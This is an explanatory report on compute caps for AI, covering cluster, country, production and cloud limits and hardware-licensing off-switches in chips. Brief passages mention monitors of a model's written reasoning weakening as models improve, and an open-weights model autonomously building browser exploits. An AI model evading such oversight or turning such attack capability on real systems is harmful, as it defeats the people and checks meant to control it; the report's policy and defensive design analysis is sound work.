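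Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which President Biden's 2023 order used as a reporting threshold for clusters. The ceiling applies to running an AI system and is meant to limit how much thinking the system can do in a given time. For a model that answers questions at a steady rate, Aguirre treats the speed of the whole cluster as the speed of the system. A company could still own several such clusters if each ran a separate system.

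The limit in the MIRI treaty is far lower. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s would be allowed only in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would then update a register of chip types, serial numbers and locations every 90 days. They would give at least 14 days' notice of every transfer. The cap therefore depends on a register much like the one that tagging would create.

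The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup>. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

Finding clusters this small would be hard. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to find the rest. They also admit that the limit may have to fall to eight chips.

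A government could also make the limit depend on a company's behaviour. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be able to acquire the very large stocks of chips needed for leading models. Similarly, only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Anyone who follows the rules would face no fixed ceiling, which would make this kind of cap easier for companies to accept.

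### Links between chips

The networking caps that Sastry and colleagues discuss limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside its group. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a similar design called the "fixed set".

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and an external connection that can carry text but not training data. Such a group could run many existing models for customers but could not efficiently join other groups to train a new one.

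The limit works because training moves far more data than inference. When groups of chips train copies of the same model, they normally have to combine their proposed corrections, called gradients, after every step. The gradients include one value for each of the model's internal numbers, so for a model with 100 billion of these numbers, they come to 200 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

At the H100's top link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, sending that much data takes about a quarter of a second. At 25 gigabits per second, it takes about a minute, and a long run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. The MIRI treaty uses 25 gigabits per second as one of its tests for whether separate machines form a single cluster. A question and its answer usually take up a few kilobytes, so even a slow connection can carry thousands of them per second.

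Al Ramiah and colleagues describe two ways to impose the limit. Data centres could install slower cables or physically separate their groups of chips. This requires no new hardware, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody rewired the building after they left. Alternatively, manufacturers could build the limit into the chips or their firmware, which would probably take several years but would be harder to undo. Either way, the chips keep working within their group when the owner reaches the limit.

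The main weakness is that training may not need fast links for much longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups. In the example above, that would cut the minute-long exchange to less than a second. A regulator could lower the speed limit, but a low enough limit would also interfere with ordinary inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend link limits only together with controls on total compute, which seems right.

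### Countries: the AI Diffusion Framework

The United States made the one large attempt to cap countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the framework was meant to keep critical technology from moving offshore and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It was also meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

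*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three tiers of countries. The first consisted of 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could install as many chips as they liked within the group. The third included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, to which the US government would refuse exports by default. The second tier covered most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. Each of these countries could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total up to the end of 2027.

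BIS, which issued the rule, set the allocations in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips can usually process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by length makes chips with different formats comparable. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824. A second-tier country's allocation was about 790 million in this unit.

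There were three main ways to get more:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's total. The buyer only had to notify BIS.
- **Approved local companies.** A company from a second-tier country that met strict security requirements could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025. The ceiling then rose to 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027.
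- **Approved companies from the United States and its closest allies.** These could build in second-tier countries under a single authorisation. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in the United States and first-tier countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

CSIS argues that the allocations would quickly have become more restrictive as chips improved. An allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. The falling chip count is slightly misleading, since those 13,000 GB300s can do as much computing as the 50,000 H100s. But the allowance would have shrunk relative to everyone else's compute, and by January 2026 it was equivalent to about 0.3% of the world's stock.

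The cap was also a poor way to limit individual models. CSIS says the rule aimed to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But at the speed in the worked example, a cluster of 49,901 H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. A limit on a country's stock of chips restricts how many large models the country can train and run much more than it restricts the size of each one. The rule had separate provisions to keep frontier training in first-tier countries.

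CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most, because the country's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put Oracle over the 7% limit. CSIS also warned that second-tier countries might work together to depend less on American technology. The rule exempted openly published models, which gave these countries another reason to favour open models, an area where China is strong.

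None of this happened, because the US government withdrew the rule before the main requirements began. The rule took effect on 13 January, according to the Federal Register (2025), but companies did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until 15 May. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The episode shows that a government can write detailed country caps, but not whether they would work.

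### Production quotas

A production quota limits how many AI chips factories can make each year. It is probably the easiest cap to check, because few companies make advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs. Chipmakers would log every batch of silicon wafers, and inspectors would compare the logs with factory output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence or its access to essential equipment.

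The MIRI treaty would allow, but not require, a limit on annual chip production. Under that limit, factories could still make enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling many chips, then leaving the treaty and training a dangerous model before anyone could respond. The treaty would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

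A quota only affects new chips. Even with a quota of zero, the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026 would remain until they wore out. A quota would slow the growth of AI compute, but anyone who already had enough chips could still train a very large model.

Sastry and colleagues list several drawbacks besides higher prices for users. Chipmakers might lose profits and would then lobby against the quota for as long as it lasted. A limit on supply can in theory increase an industry's profits by raising prices, but the researchers doubt this would happen with AI chips, because the few companies that dominate the market can already charge high prices.

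Chipmakers would also invest less in new factories, which take years and billions of dollars to build. If governments later decided that faster progress was safe and lifted the quota, they might wait years for the additional chips. A quota also gives governments no say in who gets the chips that are still made. Most would probably go to the richest buyers, which are the companies most likely to train the largest models.

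### A government "compute reserve"

Sastry and colleagues also consider an alternative that avoids some of these problems. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' newest AI chips at market prices, then sell them or rent out their computing power at whatever pace they considered safe. Manufacturers would keep their profits and their incentive to build factories, and the governments could refuse to supply large numbers of chips to unvetted buyers.

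The reserve might review its policy every six months. If it decided that AI was advancing too quickly for society to adapt, it could deliver half of each order and keep the other half for at least another six months. In the meantime, it could rent out the stored chips for low-risk AI projects or for work unrelated to AI, such as rendering graphics. The researchers compare this system to the American oil reserve, the oil producers' cartel OPEC and central banks' control of the money supply.

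The reserve would be expensive. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so holding back a million of them would tie up $25 billion. Unlike oil in a reserve, stored chips would also lose value as newer ones came out. If chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, as Epoch AI estimates, a chip stored for six months loses about a sixth of its performance relative to the newest hardware. Renting out the chips would recover some of the cost, but only if there were enough low-risk work for them.

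The government's purchases would add to demand and could raise prices for everyone else, although such a large buyer might negotiate a discount. More seriously, the reserve would give its managers great power over an entire industry. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

### Limits on cloud customers

Limits on cloud use require the least new technology, because cloud companies already measure each customer's use to bill them. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which a regulator sets the allowance and the cloud company enforces it. A developer planning a large project might have to submit the results of a safety audit before receiving more compute, and the cloud company could cut off access at any time if it found a violation. The researchers do not want cloud companies to decide who gets an exception, because the companies earn more when they grant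 one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would add identity checks modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would verify who their large customers are, record what they plan to do and report suspicious requests. Banks take such rules seriously partly because the penalties can be severe, such as the $1.3 billion fine the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its checks.

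A customer could try to avoid the limit by splitting a run across several cloud companies. If each company allowed a customer 3 million chip-hours, the run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations that needs 6.9 million would fit within the allowances of three companies, and none of them would see anything unusual. Slow connections between their data centres would make the run less efficient, but less so as distributed training improves. A regulator would have to combine the companies' records to detect such a run.

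Cloud limits also do not apply to developers that own their chips. Such limits could restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their compute, but not Google or Meta, which have their own data centres. A regulator would also need to cap training runs or clusters to restrict Google and Meta. Otherwise, the cloud limits would give those two companies an advantage over their competitors.

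## Would limiting compute limit dangerous AI?

The case for compute caps is an argument with three premises:

1. The most capable AI systems need the most compute.
2. Governments can limit compute, but they cannot limit ideas.
3. Slower growth in AI gives safety researchers and institutions time to prepare.

If all three are true, a cap would delay the most capable systems, and people would be better prepared when those systems arrived. The argument also depends on the assumption that the most capable systems are the most dangerous.

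### The evidence for the premises

There is strong evidence that more compute makes AI more capable. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that large language models in general perform predictably better as developers apply more compute. Epoch AI, in *AI in 2030*, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" in both training and inference, though it also considers better algorithms and data important. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's records, reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4.

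About half of the notable models in the records have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, which matter most here. The best models in the records used the most compute, but that doesn't prove they needed it, because a company that can afford the most chips can usually also afford the best researchers, who may account for some of the models' quality.

The second premise depends on chips being physical goods from a few suppliers. They are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls probably explain part of that gap, though American companies have also had more money to spend. Ideas have reached China more easily than chips have, judging by the performance of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

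The third premise is the least certain, but some people who build the leading models now accept a version of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for shared measures to help pace AI development. Under the plan quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as models improve, so the milestone might be a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and argued that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

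Institutions move slowly compared with AI. By December 2026, the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for 19 months without becoming law. At a rate of 4.3-fold a year, training compute grows tenfold in 19 months.

But extra time helps only if people spend it on safety. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that developers held back by a limit on pretraining, the first stage of training, could use the time to find better training methods and then progress faster once the limit rose. A cap therefore needs a plan for what researchers and regulators should achieve while it lasts. Such a plan is the most useful part of Pachocki's proposal.

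### A fixed capability gets cheaper

Whether a compute cap works depends heavily on what it is supposed to prevent. Each year it takes less compute to reach a fixed capability, such as a particular score on a science exam, but more to reach the frontier, which is whatever the best systems can do at the time.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

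The 13-fold figure measures only the cost of using a finished model, not the cost of training one. Roodman (2026) calculated it in *The plunging price of thought* from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. The price of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year when that level was new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

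Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price would reflect shrinking profit margins instead of better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found yearly falls from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Prices are clearly falling, but the figure of 13 is an average of very different rates.

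As models become cheaper to use, more people can also run a capable one on their own equipment. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several common benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Proposals for compute caps generally exempt such chips.

A training cap can do little about a capability that already exists, especially if the developer has released the model for anyone to download. It may still prevent some developers from training their own models with that capability, since a model that runs on one chip may have needed thousands to train. To prevent anyone from having a particular capability, a government has to act before the first developer achieves it.

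### The frontier needs more

Companies are still adding compute quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Josh You, Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The computing power of the total stock of chips has grown by an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

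At this pace, a cap near the frontier would start blocking the largest training runs almost immediately. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would allow another run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. But if the largest runs kept growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest one a year later would need about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which the cap would prohibit. Caps can do much more to delay new capabilities than to contain existing ones.

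The capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, is growing faster than compute. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it rose 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Agents depend on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its raw speed, and newer chips are better in all three respects. A cap on operations per second would therefore have allowed nearly 80% more agent work after one year, even without better software.

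### How fast would a fixed training cap loosen?

Better training methods and data also loosen a cap, because they let developers get more from each operation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much more. They trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

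The effect on a cap is then:

compute the cap is worth after *t* years = original cap × 1.9<sup>*t*</sup>

Suppose a government had capped training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A year later, a developer could use that much compute to train a model that would previously have taken 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. After five years, the same cap would be worth about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long a developer who obeyed the cap would need to match the training of GPT-6 Astra, with a faster, hypothetical rate for comparison:

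| Cap on a training run | Efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 7.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10.7 years | 6.2 years |

Someone who mistakenly used the 13-fold fall in prices would expect a developer to match Astra under the highest of these caps in less than 11 months.

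A fixed compute cap could slow progress considerably, even though better methods would weaken its effect over time. Without a cap, developers gain from both larger training runs and better methods. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.9-fold, the effective size of a training run grows about eightfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. With compute fixed at the cap, the same increase takes about 43 months. A regulator would have to cut the limit by nearly half every year to stop this slower growth.

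The true rate could easily be higher than 1.9. Patel and Han's largest models used only a ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and their experiment left out leading companies' unpublished methods and any training after the first stage. A cap would also give developers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Most of the gains Patel and Han found came from better data, which developers could keep collecting and filtering under a cap. But a strict limit on a company's total compute would leave less for experiments, which might slow the search.

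### The recent fall in pretraining loss

The newest evidence on the pace of training comes from OpenAI, which published a record of its models' *pretraining loss* in November 2026. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token)

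The evaluation group METR analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) presents this analysis. It reports that log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

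This does not mean training became seven times as efficient. Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute, better data or better algorithms, and the published scores do not separate these causes. A fixed cap would become less effective much faster than in the example if better methods caused most of the acceleration, but the record would support the first premise if larger training runs caused it.

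gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible explanation that involves both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in a short time. gw offers this as the explanation that others should have to disprove, without claiming to know that it is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

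If gw is right, OpenAI's record resembles what might happen when a government lifts a cap. Research continues while large training runs are impossible, chips accumulate, and the delayed progress then arrives all at once. A government could reduce this risk by raising the cap in small steps, or by limiting chip production as well as training.

Pachocki wants log-perplexity to be one of the measures used to set a limit. A better training method would then bring a developer closer to the limit instead of loosening it. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on this measure, but does not know what they will be.

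Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on a secret set of test data. A regulator would also need access to each unreleased model, whereas an inspector can count chips without seeing the model. Compute is a worse measure of capability but easier to check, so a regulator could reasonably use both.

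### Small specialised models

Some dangerous models may need little compute. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main limits of compute governance and give military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks. A model trained only on biological data might also be dangerous without being good at anything else. It may therefore be wrong to assume that the most capable systems are always the most dangerous.

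One reply is to set a lower limit for risky fields, much as the 2023 American reporting rule set a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for biological models. But a cap that low would be hard to enforce. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100 H100s could complete 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about a month, and Scher and colleagues expect that clusters smaller than that would be very hard to find. An even lower cap would also prohibit much harmless research.

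Sastry and colleagues accept that small models need other kinds of regulation. For biology, these might include controls on dangerous data or on laboratories that make DNA to order. The objection shows that caps have limits, but not that they are useless against the risks of very large models.

General models can create a similar problem once they become cheap and widely available. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws behind them. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

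GLM 5.3 is not a small specialised model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much compute such a model would need, but it does show how a serious capability can spread. A training cap might have delayed the first models with this ability, but it cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

### Capability added after pretraining

A developer can make a finished base model much more capable through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The developer can also have the model use more compute on each answer by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Both methods undermine a cap that counts only pretraining compute.

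In Lorica's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz compares GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart with similar pretraining scores, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later training and from reasoning.

How much each method contributed is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning during the same few months that progress sped up. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks.

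A compute cap can cover reinforcement learning by counting all the operations that go into a model. Aguirre's definition of a training run does this, and the MIRI treaty sets a separate limit for post-training. Counting will be difficult because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which an inspector could easily mistake for ordinary customer use. But leaving reinforcement learning out of the cap would be worse, since it would push developers towards a method that Lorica notes has alignment challenges of its own.

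Inference is harder to limit through a training cap because it happens after the model is complete. But it still needs chips, so a cap on the operations per second of a cluster or company would restrict how many agents it could run and how quickly they could work. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

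A cluster cap would restrict dangers that depend on scale or speed, such as millions of agents doing AI research at once. It would not stop a patient user from giving a model more time to work on one problem. Regulators would have to adjust the cap regularly, perhaps by measuring agent capacity directly, because newer chips do more agent work with each operation.

### Countries outside the cap

A cap that applies only in some countries gives developers a reason to work elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues warn of evasion, smuggling and "decoupling", in which countries build their own chip supply so that nobody can restrict it. If careful countries accept a cap and others do not, the most capable systems might eventually come from places with weaker safety rules. Developers can also weaken a limit on individual sites by spreading training over many of them.

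For now, few places could replace the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest but has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Horinger grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need about three years to match Colossus 2's present capacity. An American cap could therefore slow the global frontier for a while, but it would give Chinese developers time to catch up. American officials who see AI as a race with China would probably not accept that.

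An agreement between the United States and China would go much further, because the two countries have received about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. If the remaining 18% applies to the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, about 2.7 million are elsewhere, enough in principle for roughly nine training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra in 90 days. Those chips belong to many owners in many countries and would be hard to bring together, but the two governments would still have to watch for large new clusters elsewhere and control further exports. Both tasks would require knowing where the chips are.

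## How would a switch inside a chip work?

A switch inside a chip would enforce a cap on compute by stopping or slowing the chip unless an authority kept renewing its permission to run. Inspectors can count chips and courts can fine companies, but they usually act after the computing is finished, and neither can reach a chip in a hostile country.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a "security module" for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. Much of the technology is already in use. Similar mechanisms keep people from installing unauthorised apps on iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Through Intel On Demand, Intel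 sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

An AI chip switch would be harder to secure than most of these. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, engineers have mostly built chip security to protect the user from outsiders. With a licence, the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip.

### Keys, signatures and counters

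In a location check, the chip holds a secret key and signs messages with it. With a licence, the authority holds the secret key and signs the messages, and the chip holds only the matching public key, which anyone may read.

A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to sign a different message. If an owner edits a 30-day licence to read 300 days, the signature no longer fits and the chip rejects the licence. Reading the public key out of the chip doesn't help a forger, but an owner who replaced it with their own public key could sign their own licences. The chip therefore has to store the key where nobody can change it.

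A signature proves that a licence is genuine, but not that it is new. Without some further check, an owner could load the same licence every month. There are two common remedies:

- **A rising serial number.** Each licence has a higher number than the last. The chip records the highest number it has used and rejects anything that is not above it. This requires a memory that the owner cannot reset.
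- **A one-time number, or "nonce".** This works like the random number in a location check, except that the chip generates it and the authority signs it. The chip doesn't need to remember old licences.

The licence also names the chip it is for, so one licence cannot unlock thousands of chips. The last part is a counter that stores how much computing the chip may still do and goes down as the chip works.

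### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing combines these parts. "Offline" means that the chip needs no constant connection, because it carries its permission with it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a minimal version:

1. **Request.** The owner collects the identity numbers of the chips and sends them to the regulator through a web portal or even by email. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
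2. **Signed licence.** If the regulator approves, it produces a small file for each chip with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with the secret key.
3. **Delivery.** The owner loads the file onto the chip. It can arrive over a network or, at a data centre with no outside connection, on a storage device that someone carries in.
4. **Check.** When the chip starts, or when its last allowance runs out, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature fits.
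5. **Countdown.** The chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its counter. It then works normally while the counter falls.
6. **Expiry.** When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The regulator never has to see what the chip is computing. CNAS says operating licences in general require neither secret monitoring of users nor a "back door" into the hardware.

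A chip can slow down at expiry instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in the version Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024, the chip falls to 1% of its computing performance. That would probably leave the owner enough to test the chip or copy files from it.

### A 30-day licence in numbers

The size of an allowance follows from the speed of the chip:

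allowance = useful operations per second × seconds

An H100 that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, so a 30-day licence would allow about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. In a data centre with 10,000 such chips, one month's licences would allow about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The 90-day training run in the earlier example would need three licences per chip.

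If the licences ran out and the chips fell to 1% of their speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years. Slowing the chips is still weaker than stopping them, because a country with a very large stock would keep some useful capacity. A million throttled chips could in theory do as much arithmetic as 10,000 at full speed.

The calculation assumes that the chip counts operations, so a "30-day" licence lasts 30 days only if the chip runs at the expected speed. The licence would last 60 days on a chip that sat idle half the time, and 12 days on one that managed to run at its full 16-bit peak.

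Petrie would instead count clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The paper's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, an H100 would use up the licence in a little over six days, whether it was doing useful work or waiting for data. Petrie prefers cycles because all AI chips can count them, they closely follow the time a chip is in use, and a chip probably has several clocks that it can compare to detect tampering.

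Counting cycles works well enough for turning chips on and off, but it caps compute only loosely. With 30 days of cycles, an owner who reached the chip's full peak could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, more than twice as many as the regulator had planned for. A regulator who wants a cap should count operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other quantities a chip could meter, such as energy, transfers to memory and traffic between chips. A limit on traffic between chips would mostly affect jobs that many chips share, such as training large models. Metering several quantities would also make the record harder to falsify.

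### How long should a licence last?

A regulator cannot take back a licence once it has issued it. Suppose a company loads new 30-day licences onto 100,000 H100s, and the next day the government decides that all large training must stop. The chips can still perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the licences expire, as many as the threshold in the 2023 American reporting rule. With one-day licences, they could perform only about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

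Shorter licences let the switch take effect sooner, but they require more deliveries, which creates more chances for one to fail. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the same trade-off for changes to the rules. If chips need a licence only every three months, their owners can ignore a new rule for that long. For data centres that want no outgoing connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, so licences could arrive often without creating a path for secrets to leave.

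Owners might also save licences for later. If a company receives twelve monthly licences for each chip but uses only six, it can keep its chips running for half a year after the regulator stops signing. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue each new licence only after the chip produces a signed report that it has used the previous one. Licences could instead carry a calendar date, but the chip would then need a reliable clock that its owner cannot set back.

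### What happens when contact is lost?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an expiring licence as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner can block a kill command.

The chip has no way to tell whether its owner has pulled out the cable or a storm has brought down the line, so each design treats both cases alike:

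| Design | If contact is lost | If the authority permanently loses its secret keys |
|---|---|---|
| Kill command over a live connection | The chip keeps running | Nobody can stop the chip |
| Permission checked constantly over a network | The chip stops almost at once | The chip stops almost at once, for good |
| Offline licence with a full stop | The chip runs until its allowance is used up | The chip then stops for good |
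| Offline licence with a slowdown | The chip runs until its allowance is used up, then slows to 1% | The chip stays at 1% |

Whether a design fails safely depends on which outcome people fear. If the danger is a training run that nobody should finish, the kill command fails unsafely because the run continues. Designs that stop the chips are unsafe when a hospital depends on them. An offline licence is a compromise, since it gives honest owners some time to restore contact but also lets dishonest owners keep computing for that long.

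Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to receive new ones by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. Losing the signing keys would be much worse, because it would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. The authority would need encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

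A power cut also causes a problem, because in both of Petrie's designs the chip loses its unused allowance when it switches off. If licences have rising serial numbers, the owner can keep a few spare ones and restart without contacting anyone. If the chip uses one-time numbers, it generates new ones when it starts, so licences from before the power cut won't work. A data centre that lost power and its network connection at the same time would then stay shut until someone had carried the new numbers to the authority and brought back new licences.

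Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose softening a shutdown with a "baseline ruleset", a set of computations that a chip could always perform without a licence. It might cover small clusters with slow outside connections, or specific models and simulations that authorities had signed as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights for chip owners. But an owner who needs only the baseline would never have to install an update, so regulators could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline.

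### A lock in the firmware

Petrie's 2024 design adds the licence check to a chip's firmware, so it could work on chips that companies already own. It relies on three existing security features:

- **Secure boot.** The chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, which prevents the owner from loading a version without the licence check.
- **Rollback protection.** The chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and this number can only rise. Otherwise the owner could reinstall a genuine but older version from before the licence check existed.
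- **Secure permanent memory.** The chip keeps its identity number and its record of used licences where the owner cannot alter them.

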